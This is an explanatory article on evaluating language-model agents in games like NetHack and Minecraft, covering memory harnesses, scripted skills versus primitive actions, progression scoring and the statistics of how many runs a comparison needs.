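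The history may also exceed the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Paglieri and colleagues found that a single recorded NetHack game can take up more than 700,000 tokens. Some recent models accept a million tokens or more, but their answers tend to get worse as the text gets longer, an effect researchers call *context rot*.

A common compromise is to let the agent keep notes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues built a version for Craftax called Guided Memory. Every five steps, and after important events, a separate call to the model updates notes on plans, lessons and dangers, and a list of landmarks on each floor. They compared it with a basic harness that gave the model the conversation so far, including the last eight observations and actions.

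The notes helped only when the model had enough time to reason. With the basic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score levelled off at about 11% as it reasoned more, but with Guided Memory it reached 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, did better without the notes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Guided Memory also included a longer game guide and advice for each floor.

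An agent that keeps notes must decide what to record before it knows what will matter. It may see no reason to record the location of a lighting shop it passes at turn 2,000, and then be unable to look it up when it needs candles at turn 30,000.

### PRO-LONG: keep everything and search it

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, proposed keeping a complete record outside the prompt and letting the agent search it. Their method relies on *coding agents*, language models that can open files, run commands and write short programs. In NetHack it works as follows:

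1. The harness writes the current observation, in BALROG's text format, at the end of a log file.
2. The agent searches the log. It can look for a word or write a Python program that, for example, collects every staircase it has seen.
3. The agent submits up to 30 game commands.
4. The harness carries them out in order. It stops early if the hero takes damage, changes level or meets a new monster, so that the agent can reconsider.
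5. The harness adds the actions and their results to the log, without summarising or deleting anything, and calls the agent again.

Suppose the hero has returned to dungeon level 3 and needs the staircase down. The agent can search its log for the last time it used the "down" command on level 3 and read the hero's position from that entry. It needs only a few lines for this, so the log can grow far beyond the context window while each prompt stays short.

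Fox and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules. Cutting the agent's context from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 lowered its score only when it didn't have the log. Being able to write programs also helped. An agent that could only read the log scored 23%, adding word search raised this to 27%, and adding Python raised it to 38%.

How a harness preserves history can affect even a very strong model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a different set of ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward notes of its own choosing and 99.9% in a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning.

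### Five games on one seed

Fox and colleagues tested whether NetHack agents could learn from their own deaths by having each agent play five games in a row, which they called a *lifetime*. Every game in a lifetime used the same seed and could last up to 20,000 actions. The log carried over from one game to the next.

The comparison agent used the same model and programming tools but had no log. It received the current observation in its prompt and could save its own notes and helper programs. Both agents therefore had some form of memory, and the experiment compares a complete record with whatever an agent chooses to write down.

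Fox and colleagues took the best of the five progression scores in each lifetime and averaged these across lifetimes:

| Model | Lifetimes per version | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log helped only modestly in the first game, when it contained nothing from earlier attempts, and most of its advantage came in later games. Several agents with the log scored below 5% in their first one or two games and later reached between 20% and 40%, while most agents' scores without it stayed very low. The best lifetime reached 40.8% with GPT-5.6 and 37.9% with Kimi K3.

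These results show that the log helped the agents use what had happened in earlier games, but not what kind of information helped. With a fixed seed, agents can benefit both from general lessons, such as retreating when the hero has few hit points, and from facts that apply only to that seed, such as the location of a staircase or the effect of a pink potion.

Some facts repeat in every game played with the same seed. NetHack shuffles the appearances of items before the player's first move, so if pink potions put the hero to sleep in game one, they will do so again in game five. The first level is also the same.

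Whether deeper levels repeat depends on how the harness handles random numbers. If level-building uses the same sequence of random numbers as combat, an extra fight on level 1 will change level 2, because the game builds level 2 only when the hero arrives. A researcher could use the logs to compare the maps from the five games and see how much repeated.

The prompt at the start of each new attempt also mentioned the seed, which indicated that the world was the same, and included an instruction to use what the agent had learned. An agent that looks up the old route to the stairs is following that instruction, but the route would be useless in a new dungeon.

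The agents without the log also played on a fixed seed and could have written down the same facts. The gap between the two groups is therefore fair evidence that the log preserves useful information better than the agents' own notes do, but much weaker evidence that agents with a log become better at NetHack.

For the same reason, the 40.8% is not comparable with ordinary BALROG scores, which come from independent games. The best first game, at 25.7%, is a closer match because the agent had no earlier attempt to draw on. It beat GPT-6 Astra's 20.6%, which Fox and colleagues give as the highest score among the published BALROG leaderboard games. But it was the best of several first games, and besides the log, the agent had programming tools and a page of survival advice that covered hunger, prayer and when to avoid a fight.

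Changing the seed would separate the two kinds of learning. One group of agents could play four games on one seed, then a fifth in a new dungeon with the old log still available. A second group would play the same new dungeon with an empty log. If the first group did better, its advantage would have to come from lessons that carry over between dungeons. If the two groups did equally well, the gains in the original experiment probably came from remembering a particular dungeon.

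## Choosing the actions: key presses, scripted skills or the agent's own code

The designer of a test also chooses what the agent can do at each step, which affects how much of the work is left to the model. The agent may send the game's own commands one at a time, pick from skills that a programmer wrote in advance, or write and run its own programs.

| Design | What the model sends | Who works out the details | What the test measures |
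|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | "east", "throw" | the model, at every step | strategy, tactics and use of the interface, all mixed together |
| Scripted skills | "explore", "fight_melee" | a programmer, before the test | the choice of what to do next |
| The agent's own code | a program, such as one that mines all the iron ore nearby | the model, when it writes the program | planning, programming and debugging |

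An agent that uses primitive actions has to get each step right as well as plan well. In a game that Cupiał and colleagues recorded, GPT-5 threw a javelin by sending "throw", then the item's letter, "i", and then "east". The final score would not show whether an agent had made a slip in that sequence or planned badly. Scripted skills, and scripts that steer the units in a StarCraft II battle, prevent such slips but also leave the agent fewer decisions to make.

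### A skill as an option

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a formal definition of a skill. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called it an *option* and gave it three parts, written ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩:

- *I*, the initiation set, contains the situations in which the option may start.
- *π*, the policy, gives the probability of each primitive action in each situation while the option runs.
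- *β*, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops when it reaches each situation.

One of their examples is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, which always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between "east" and "explore" in the same way. A second policy, which in a language-model agent is the model itself, picks a new option each time the last one ends.

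NetHack hides much of its state, so Cupiał and colleagues define the three parts over the game's history instead of its current state. They let every skill start at any time. A skill stops when it has finished its task or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of hit points.

Nothing restricts when a skill may start, so the model can call one that has nothing to do. GPT-5 called the skill "fight_ranged", which returned without taking a step, so it threw its javelin without the skill. The harness can report that a skill did nothing, but the model then has to find another way to act.

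### One call to "explore"

This invented example shows what happens after the model calls a skill and before it regains control. A Valkyrie stands in a room with one unexplored exit, and the agent uses CodeHack, Cupiał and colleagues' skill library.

1. The model answers "explore". The harness starts the Python procedure with that name.
2. The procedure reads a stored map of the level, which includes squares already seen, doors and known traps. It plans a route to somewhere new that avoids hazards.
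3. It sends one primitive action, "east", and the game advances.
4. The harness updates the map, the inventory and the hero's condition. It then runs checks called *panic handlers*. One stops the skill if the hero has lost hit points, and another stops it if a hostile monster that can reach the hero has newly appeared.
5. If no check stops the skill, the procedure chooses its next action from the updated map.
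6. On the 23rd step a jackal comes into view. The second check ends the skill, the harness records that it took 23 primitive actions, and the model receives a new observation.

The model might now choose "fight_melee". It made one decision in 23 steps and saw none of the observations in between, so it relies on the panic handlers to return control when something goes wrong. If none of them checks for hunger, a long exploration can continue after a "Hungry" message appears.

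### NetPlay and its seven-rule rival

Language models relied on scripted skills from their first attempts at the full game. Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues built NetPlay, an agent in which GPT-4 Turbo chose from a list of skills (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). They began with simple navigation skills such as "move_to", but the model struggled to explore a level with them. They then added "explore_level", which uncovers squares, opens doors and searches for hidden corridors. Its strategy came from autoascend, a hand-written program that won the 2021 NetHack Challenge.

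The designers wrote other skills to accommodate GPT-4's mistakes about the interface. The model often acted as if it could name an item when it sent "drink", or pick up an object from across the room, and these skills made both possible.

To find out how much the model contributed, Jeurissen and colleagues also wrote a controller that called the same skills according to seven fixed rules. In order of priority, it closed menus, fought nearby monsters, healed when health fell below 60%, ate when hungry, picked up food and potions, went downstairs once it had explored the level, and otherwise explored. All the agents played Valkyries.

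| Agent | Games | Average score | Average depth | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetPlay | 20 | 285 | 2.60 | 1,292 |
| NetPlay with a strategy guide | 10 | 405 | 2.00 | 2,627 |
| Seven rules, same skills | 100 | 250 | 2.35 | 1,306 |
| autoascend | 100 | 11,342 | 4.01 | 21,170 |

GPT-4 beat the seven rules by a quarter of a dungeon level, which is probably noise. The paper labels its margins as standard errors, but NetPlay's margin of 1.39 levels makes more sense as the spread between single games. If so, the standard error is 1.39/√20, or about 0.3 levels, which is larger than GPT-4's lead.

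The model's advantage was flexibility. In small custom rooms, NetPlay carried out an ordered list of tasks in all five attempts. When told to hit a statue with a wand, it succeeded once in five attempts, often because it stood on the statue and zapped itself. When told to stand beside the statue and fire towards it, it succeeded every time. An agent running the seven rules could not follow instructions, but a full-game score does not measure that difference.

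### CodeHack: one runtime, three sets of actions

NetPlay had no version that played with key presses alone, so it could not show how much the skills helped. Cupiał and colleagues made that comparison in September 2026 with CodeHack, which runs every agent through the same software, with the same map memory, observations and prompt template, and varies only whether the agent gets primitives, skills or both.

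The library has 78 skills in five families:

| Family | Skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, navigation and search | 16 | explore, goto_room, descend_stairs |
| Combat | 9 | fight_melee, goto_choke_point, engrave_elbereth |
| Doors, terrain and special places | 11 | open_doors, leave_shop, dip_for_excalibur |
| Picking up and wearing items | 23 | pickup_food, wear_helm |
| Food, prompts, recovery and dropping items | 19 | eat_corpse_floor, pray, emergency_escape |

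Fourteen models played without any training on the game. Each played 64 games with each set of actions, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of the cost. A game lasted at most 5,000 steps, too few for a realistic chance of winning. These are the averages across models:

| | Primitives | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
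| NetHack's own score | 84 | 318 | 291 |
| Tokens per episode | 6.7 million | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |
| Cost per episode | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

All 14 models made more progress with skills than with primitives. Skills also cut the average cost of an episode by 86%, because ordinary code carried out most of the steps and the harness called the model about a fifth as often.

GPT-5 accounts for more than four-fifths of the average cost with primitives, but skills still cut the average for the other models from about $0.80 to $0.14, a saving of roughly 83%. Two of the smaller Gemma models, however, used more tokens with skills than with primitives.

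GPT-5 was the strongest model in the experiment, and the set of actions made a large difference to its results:

| GPT-5 | Primitives | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | 1.78% | 4.64% |
| Games reaching dungeon level 2 | 34% | 94% |
| Games reaching dungeon level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| Cost per episode | $50.41 | $6.44 |
| Cost of 32 episodes | $1,613.12 | $206.08 |

With primitives, GPT-5 never left the first level in two-thirds of its 32 games and reached level 4 in only one, compared with 27 games with skills. The 32 games with primitives cost as much as about 250 games with skills, which would have been enough to measure the average far more precisely.

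Even so, 4.64% is a low score. Cupiał and colleagues say that some of the agents' remaining failures occur in situations that need fine tactical control, rare knowledge of the game or long-term resource management. The 78 skills do not supply these.

### When the menu lacks the right skill

An agent that has both skills and primitives can use primitives when no skill fits. In one game, GPT-5 was in a vault, a closed treasure room, carrying 650 gold pieces. A guard told it to drop the gold and follow him out. The "explore" skill took no steps, and the library had no skill for dropping gold. GPT-5 sent "drop" and "$", walked east along the guard's corridor with two more primitives, and then returned to "explore".

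GPT-5 dropped the gold only after opening and cancelling unrelated menus and walking north and back again. A model with both sets of actions must decide which kind to use as well as what to do, and some models handled this badly. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.89% with skills alone and 0.13% with both. Six other models had slightly higher average scores with both, but most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

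Cupiał and colleagues tested how much the agents depended on each family of skills by removing one family at a time and having Gemma 4 31B play 64 games under each condition. Removing exploration, navigation and search hurt performance most, particularly when the agent had no primitives to fall back on. This is partly a result of how the skills were grouped, since this family includes the skills for using stairs, and an agent that cannot use stairs can hardly descend. Agents with primitives generally lost less performance, but they did not fully make up for the missing skills.

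In the same comparison on seven short MiniHack tasks, skills gave GPT-5 a larger advantage, averaging 55 percentage points. It solved nearly all the corridor tasks, which only require finding the stairs. On a task where the hero must find a wand of death and use it to kill a minotaur, its success rate rose from 28% to 97%. On the hardest quest, which combines a maze, a river of lava and a minotaur, the rate rose from zero to 25%.

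The lava results need careful interpretation because the menu of skills reveals much of the answer. The designers added seven skills for MiniHack, with names such as "cross_lava_river" and "freeze_lava_wand", whereas models in BALROG's version of these quests had to work out the crossing for themselves.

### Training with each set of actions

Skills also affect how fast a model improves with training. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for increases in their NetHack score. The figures below are the two models' average results before and after 264 training updates.

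| Actions | Deepest level before | Deepest level after | Gain in levels | Gain in progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitives | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 1.5 points |
| Skills | 2.47 | 5.18 | 2.72 | 2.4 points |
| Both | 1.65 | 4.89 | 3.24 | 2.6 points |

The models gained 7.2 times as much depth with skills as with primitives, but only about 1.5 times as much progression. Progression also counts experience levels, so the agents with primitives probably made much of their gain by fighting monsters near the top of the dungeon.

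The training budget also favoured skills, because every agent learned from the same number of decisions and one decision to "explore" can cover dozens of steps. The agents with skills therefore saw more of the game, but they still learned faster when the researchers plotted the results against hours of training instead of updates.

The best result came from training Qwen 3.5 4B to imitate 1,024 games played by Gemma 4 31B, then continuing with reinforcement learning. The trained model reached 5.25% with skills, above the 4.64% that GPT-5 reached without this training.

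### Agents that write their own programs

An agent that can write its own code isn't limited to the skills that the programmers of a scripted library thought of. Kenny reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness and helper code before it won NetHack, and in October 2026 a team of agents finished Minecraft in a similar way.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) gave four agents the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Each agent controlled one character by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agent ran a program, read the text it returned, and wrote the next one. These programs also fit the definition of an option, because the agent decides when to start one, the code determines what it does, and it stops when it finishes or reaches a time limit that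 the agent set. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds.

The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, using 2,783 programs. Within two hours, the agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, Minecraft's underworld. Defeating the dragon took much longer, and it killed them 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. The agent worked out that the players could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside each pillar and climbing up. Destroying all ten took another four hours and 40 minutes.

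The agents built their own skill library, saving 42 helper functions for use in later programs, including one that kept a character afloat in water. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in the way Mineflayer crafts items, and a function with the fix appears in 655 programs by all four agents. In 1,519 programs, the agents used a counter they had written to stop leftover code from an earlier program. Still, 22% of the programs ended in an error.

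Some programs did things that a fixed menu of actions probably wouldn't offer. To find the portal to the dragon, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards the nearest portal, from different places. It recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room.

The agents still started with some help. Mineflayer came with a pathfinding plugin that plans routes around obstacles, much as CodeHack's navigation skills do. Mineflayer also reported blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, neither of which a human player can see. Faldor and colleagues added no tools or strategy of their own, but the agents had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training.

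The game was also more forgiving than NetHack. The agents played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill. They died 605 times, about once every eleven minutes per player, and came back each time, which a NetHack hero cannot do. The run therefore tested persistence and recovery after failure much more than caution.

It was a single run, the first the team launched, so it does not show how often the method works. The server restarted six times. At introductory prices, the model calls up to the win cost about $520. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test that ended without a win, but that test used a different model, so comparing the two cannot show what writing programs contributed.

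Other set-ups have also beaten the Ender Dragon. Faldor and colleagues mention a single Claude Opus 5 agent that did it on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level tools. A second project won in Peaceful mode, on a fixed world that speedrunners use. All three runs ended with the dragon defeated, but they differed in tools, difficulty and how much the world could vary.

### Do the skills play the game?

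If seven rules can match GPT-4 when both use the same skills, the results may depend more on the programmer who wrote the skills than on the model. CodeHack's results give this objection some support. With skills, Llama 3.1 8B reached dungeon level 2.48 on average, while GPT-5, a far more capable model, reached only 1.50 with primitives. On this measure, the choice of actions mattered more than the choice between those two models.

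The menu can also reveal strategy, because the harness gives the model each skill's name and a short description. An agent that sees "dip_for_excalibur" learns that dipping a sword may produce Excalibur, a powerful weapon. "Engrave_elbereth" refers to a word that frightens most monsters when the hero writes it on the floor. An agent with primitives has to remember these tricks unprompted.

But results also depend on the model choosing the skills. With the same 78 skills, progression ranged from 0.23% for Gemma 3 4B to 4.64% for GPT-5, a twentyfold difference. The CodeHack experiment did not include a fixed-rule controller like NetPlay's seven rules for comparison. GPT-5's 4.64% would be much stronger evidence of good judgement if fixed rules scored 1% with these skills than if they scored 4%.

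A library that raises every model's score may not matter to an evaluator who wants to compare models, provided they all get the same one. In CodeHack's results, ranking the 14 models by progression gives nearly the same order with primitives as with skills. The rank correlation is about 0.94, where 1 means identical orders.

Skills can make differences between models clearer. With primitives, the two weakest models both scored zero, while with skills one scored 0.23% and the other 0.89%. At the top, GPT-5's lead over Gemma 4 31B grew from about two standard errors to three.

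However, whether Gemma 4 E4B or Llama 3.1 8B played NetHack better depended on the action set. With primitives, Gemma scored 0.62% and Llama 0.12%, but with skills, Llama scored 1.59% and Gemma 1.24%. Their settings also differed, since the Gemma 4 models reasoned before acting and the Llama models did not.

A shared library can also suit one model better than another. Cupiał and colleagues found and fixed faults in their skills partly by watching GPT-5 play, so the library may best fit the way GPT-5 plays. This could have widened GPT-5's lead when the models used skills, but it would not explain its lead when they used primitives. Scores from different libraries cannot go in one ranking, because a better "explore" skill would raise the score of every model that used it.

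### What to report about the actions

A reader needs enough detail to tell which decisions the model made. For a test with scripted skills, that means publishing:

- the full list of actions, with the descriptions that the model saw
- the code for each skill, including its side effects (NetPlay's movement skills attack any monster in the way unless the model turns this off)
- the events that interrupt a skill and return control to the model
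- how the designers developed the skills, and which models they used to test them
- the number of model calls and of primitive actions in each episode, and which of the two the step limit counts
- the score of a simple rule-based controller with the same skills

When agents write their own code, a report on the test should include more than the list of actions. It should name the libraries the agents received and any information those libraries expose that a human player would not have. It should also say whether the agents began with code from earlier attempts, whether they could search the web, and whether anyone edited their programs. Faldor and colleagues disclose that their agents had a web search tool and that none of the programs made a network request. They also recorded every program with its output, so an investigator can trace a success or a death to the code that produced it.

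## Scoring a run and deciding how many runs to make

Before anyone can compare two agents, the record of each game has to become a number. Researchers mostly use four kinds of score.

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game points | whatever the game's designers chose to reward | an agent can collect points without getting closer to winning |
| Milestones | how many steps on a prepared list the agent completed | whoever writes the list decides what matters |
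| Win rate | the share of games won | every agent that cannot yet win scores zero |
| Progression | how often human players who got this far went on to win | the agent may be much weaker than those players |

Win rate is the easiest score to interpret, and it works well when the difficulty is adjustable. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win this card-based dungeon game over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. In NetHack, every language model before September 2026 would have had a win rate of zero.

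Milestones give partial credit. The research organisation Epoch AI scores the card game Earthborne Rangers by the share of 21 objectives that a model completes, and marks human players' scores on the same chart. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 milestones for Minecraft, worth from 10 points for early ones such as gathering wood to 300 for the last. A run scores the value of the highest milestone it reaches. Because the researchers chose these values themselves, they also report the share of runs that reached each milestone, which does not depend on them.

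### Points without progress

NetHack awards points for going deeper, killing monsters, collecting gold, identifying objects and eating. An agent can do most of this near the top of the dungeon, but winning requires retrieving the Amulet from the bottom.

Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models to raise their NetHack score. With primitive actions, both ended up with about nine times as many points as before, but their average depth rose by less than half a level. The extra fighting probably made their heroes stronger, but the ninefold rise in points greatly overstates their progress toward winning.

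Points also vary widely among players who achieve the same thing. Paglieri and colleagues note that winning scores range from a few hundred thousand to several million. In the CodeHack experiment, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 E4B had almost identical progression (1.79% and 1.78%) when they could use both skills and primitives, but Llama collected 55% more points and Gemma went slightly deeper into the dungeon.

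### How BALROG calculates progression

Paglieri and colleagues based progression on what happened to human players. They used recorded games from *Dungeons and Data* (2022), a large NetHack dataset, and noted the dungeon levels and experience levels each player reached and whether the player won. For a dungeon level *d*, the calculation amounts to:

*p*_D(*d*) = (games that reached level *d* and ended in a win) / (games that reached level *d*)

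If 1,000 players reached a certain level and 300 of them went on to win, reaching that level is worth 30%. A second curve, *p*_X(*x*), does the same for experience level *x*. Paglieri and colleagues set the starting level on both curves to 0% and a win to 100%. For a game that ends without a win, the score is

progression = max(*p*_D(*d*\*), *p*_X(*x*\*)),

where *d*\* is the deepest dungeon level and *x*\* the highest experience level the hero reached.

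Taking the higher value allows for different styles of play. A careful player may spend thousands of turns gaining experience near the surface before going deeper, and would look like a beginner if scored on depth alone. The hand-written program autoascend averaged dungeon level 4.0 in Jeurissen and colleagues' tests, while GPT-5 averaged 5.7 with CodeHack's skills. Autoascend is probably the stronger player, since it averaged nearly nine times as many points, although its games were also much longer.

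According to *NetHack Progression Metric*, the page for the metric's code, dungeon level 15 is worth 30% and experience level 12 is worth 33%.

We can work out a value for the bottom of the curves from one of BALROG's 2024 results. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing with image input, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4 in its best game. Its average score over five games was 0.48%, with a standard error of 0.48. When scores cannot be negative, the average and standard error are equal only if exactly one game scored above zero. That game must have scored about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%, so neither dungeon level 3 nor experience level 4 can be worth more than that.

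| Invented run | Deepest level | Experience level | Depth curve | Experience curve | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diver takes every staircase and dies on arriving at level 15 | 15 | 4 | 30% | at most 2.4% | 30% |
| The builder fights on the first three levels until it dies | 3 | 12 | at most 2.4% | 33% | 33% |

The diver's score is misleading. The 30% describes people who reached level 15, who had usually built characters that could survive there. A hero with experience level 4 has a much smaller chance of winning from there. A hero who dies one turn after arriving also gets as much credit as one who clears the level.

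The builder's score has a different problem. A third hero who reached both dungeon level 15 and experience level 12 would also get 33%, though in a far better position than either of the others. Equipment doesn't count either, so a hero with a way to survive Medusa's gaze scores no more than one without it.

A curve based on both dungeon level and experience level would deal with the diver, but few people reach dungeon level 15 with such a weak character, so the estimate would be unreliable. It would be simpler to report both levels alongside the progression score. In Cupiał and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 31B scored 1.45% with primitives, and the older Gemma 3 27B scored 1.26% with skills. Gemma 3 reached an average depth of 2.09, compared with 1.05 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 almost never left the top level, so it must have earned nearly all of its progression through experience.

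### What an average over six games hides

Paglieri and colleagues' BALROG leaderboard ranks models by "% Progress", the average across its games. Among models given pictures in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, 35.5% across five games (excluding TextWorld), but it scored only 1.2% in NetHack.

| Game | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with pictures |
|---|---|
| BabyAI | 82.0% (calculated from the average) |
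| Crafter | 37.3% |
| Baba Is AI | 34.5% |
| MiniHack | 22.5% |
| NetHack | 1.2% |
| Average | 35.5% |

A model can climb the ranking without getting any better at NetHack, the hardest game. If Claude had scored zero on NetHack, its average would have fallen by only 0.2 points. Multiplying its NetHack score by ten would have raised the average by 2.1 points, less than the 3.6 points it would have gained from a perfect score on BabyAI, which people master in seconds.

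The percentages also measure different things. Paglieri and colleagues score each BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI task as either 0 or 100 but give partial credit in Crafter and NetHack, so an average of 35% does not mean that a model got about a third of the way through each game.

### What five games can settle

In BALROG's 2024 paper, o1-preview had the best NetHack result, averaging 1.57% ± 0.40 over five games with different seeds. The 0.40 is the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary across repeated sets of five games. It equals *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation (the typical spread of single-game scores) and *n* is the number of games. Here *s* is 0.40 × √5, or about 0.9 percentage points.

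With only five games, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, or from about 0.5% to 2.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average with pictures, 1.16% ± 0.42, is well inside that range. The gap between the two models is 0.41 points, with a standard error of √(0.40² + 0.42²), or 0.58. Five games per model are therefore too few to tell which model played better. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take about 80 games per model.

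Some scores in the same results look more certain than they are. BALROG lists GPT-4o at 0.37 ± 0.37, which means that one game scored about 1.85% and the other four scored zero. Several models are listed at 0 ± 0 because all five of their games scored zero, but a model that scored above zero in 45% of its games would still have a 5% chance of that result.

NetHack had the fewest games of any part of the benchmark because it is a single task. Baba Is AI has 40 puzzles, and running each with five seeds gave 200 games per model.

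Stronger agents can need even more games, because their results tend to vary more. GPT-5 with CodeHack's skills averaged 4.64% over 32 games, with a standard error of 0.38 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between games, more than twice o1-preview's. With only five games, the standard error would have been close to 1 point.

Readers also need to know what varied between repetitions. Cupiał and colleagues calculated errors for untrained models from separate games. For models trained by reinforcement learning, they trained three times, averaged 64 games for each trained model, and calculated the error from the three averages. That error shows whether training again would give a similar result, which can't be learned from extra games with one trained model.

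### Why the best of several runs looks better

A best-of-*k* score is the highest score among *k* games, and it rises with *k* even if the agent never improves. If an event has probability *p* in each independent game, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* games is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For an event that happens in 10% of games:

| Games played | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
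| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Someone who plays 50 games and reports only the best one will almost certainly have a success to show.

Best-of-*k* also favours erratic agents. Suppose agent A scores 5% in every game, while agent B scores 15% in a fifth of its games and zero in the rest. A has the higher average, 5% to B's 3%. But over five games, B has a 67% chance of scoring 15% at least once, so its best-of-five score averages about 10%, twice A's.

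*Leaderboard*, an experimental ranking for the older dungeon game Rogue, lists the most gold an agent collected in any of five ten-minute runs on the same seed. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 23 pieces of gold could be its usual result or one lucky run. Rog-O-Matic, a program written to play Rogue, collected 923, and luck is very unlikely to explain that gap.

Reporting the best run still makes sense when the question is whether an agent can do something at all. GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win, which Kenny says came on its third attempt, showed that a language model can win the game. But one win in three games is very little evidence of how often Astra would win, since it is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The runs also ended with the win, and stopping at the first success tends to make the observed rate too high.

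### Comparing agents on the same worlds

Scores vary between games partly because the worlds differ. An agent that starts beside a food shop has an easier time than one that starts beside a monster. Testing both agents on the same worlds removes much of this luck from the comparison.

*EviCraft* uses this design to find out how much Minecraft agents benefit from tools that can locate hidden ore. In the grounded version (G), the tools know only what the character has recently seen or touched. In the loaded version (L), they can also read blocks hidden underground nearby, as standard Minecraft tools do. Yi and colleagues ran each model five times with each version in each of ten worlds, always starting from the same saved state. They estimated the benefit as

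Δ = (1/*W*) × Σ (*Ȳ*_w,L − *Ȳ*_w,G),

where *W* is the number of worlds and *Ȳ*_w,L and *Ȳ*_w,G are the average scores in world *w* with each version. The calculation first averages the five repetitions, then subtracts G from L within each world, and finally averages the ten differences. If diamonds lie close to the start in one world, both versions score higher there, and the subtraction removes much of that shared advantage.

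Yi and colleagues calculated a confidence interval with the *bootstrap*, which draws ten worlds at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates Δ. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the average score rose from 139.6 to 176.8, a gain of 37.2 points with an interval from 30.8 to 44.2. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B gained 10.0 points, but its interval ran from −0.4 to 23.2, so the experiment does not establish that the model benefited.

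The bootstrap draws whole worlds because five runs in one world are not five independent tests. A tool that finds hidden ore may help a lot in one world and hardly at all in another, and repeating the same world does not reveal that variation. If the true benefit varies between worlds with standard deviation *τ*, and single runs within a world vary with standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the estimate is roughly

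*τ*²/*W* + 2*σ*²/(*W* × *R*),

where *R* is the number of repetitions per world. More repetitions reduce only the second term, while more worlds reduce both. With money for 50 runs per version, 50 worlds played once each would therefore give a more precise overall estimate than ten worlds played five times. Repetitions are useful for measuring the benefit in a particular world.

Scores can also be paired by model. All 14 models in the CodeHack experiment played with both skills and primitives, and skills raised average progression by 1.29 points. The standard error of that gain, calculated from the 14 differences, is 0.18. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would double it to 0.36, because some models are much better than others with either set of actions.

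Testing two agents on the same seeds may help less in NetHack than in Minecraft. NetHack agents that act differently may meet different later levels even on the same seed, so they share less luck as their games diverge.

### A procedure for planning a test

1. **Choose the main score and the smallest difference worth detecting.** Do this before seeing any results, so that a lucky score cannot influence the choice.

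2. **Play about ten trial games per agent with a generous step limit.** Record progression at several points in each game, such as after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. Note the spread of the scores and how each game ended.

3. **Set the step limit from the trial games.** If the limit ends many games while the hero is still alive, the test partly measures speed and favours diving over building a strong character. Besides its 5,000-step limit, CodeHack ended games after 150 steps without progress. If a longer limit costs too much, try it on one agent to see whether the conclusion changes. When Yi and colleagues doubled the time for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash with grounded tools, its score rose by 7.4 points but stayed 29.8 points below its score with loaded tools and half the time.

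4. **Calculate the number of games.** For two agents playing separate worlds, each needs about *n* = 16*s*²/*δ*² games, where *s* is the standard deviation of single games and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With GPT-5's spread of 2.15 points and a target difference of 1 point, that is 74 games per agent. At CodeHack's prices, they would cost about $480 with skills and $3,700 with primitives. If the agents play the same worlds once each, they need about 8*s*_d²/*δ*² worlds, where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores.

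5. **Play the planned number of new games and count all of them.** Leave out the trial games, and do not stop early because of a good result or discard a game because the agent died quickly. If software crashes force some games to be replayed, report how many.

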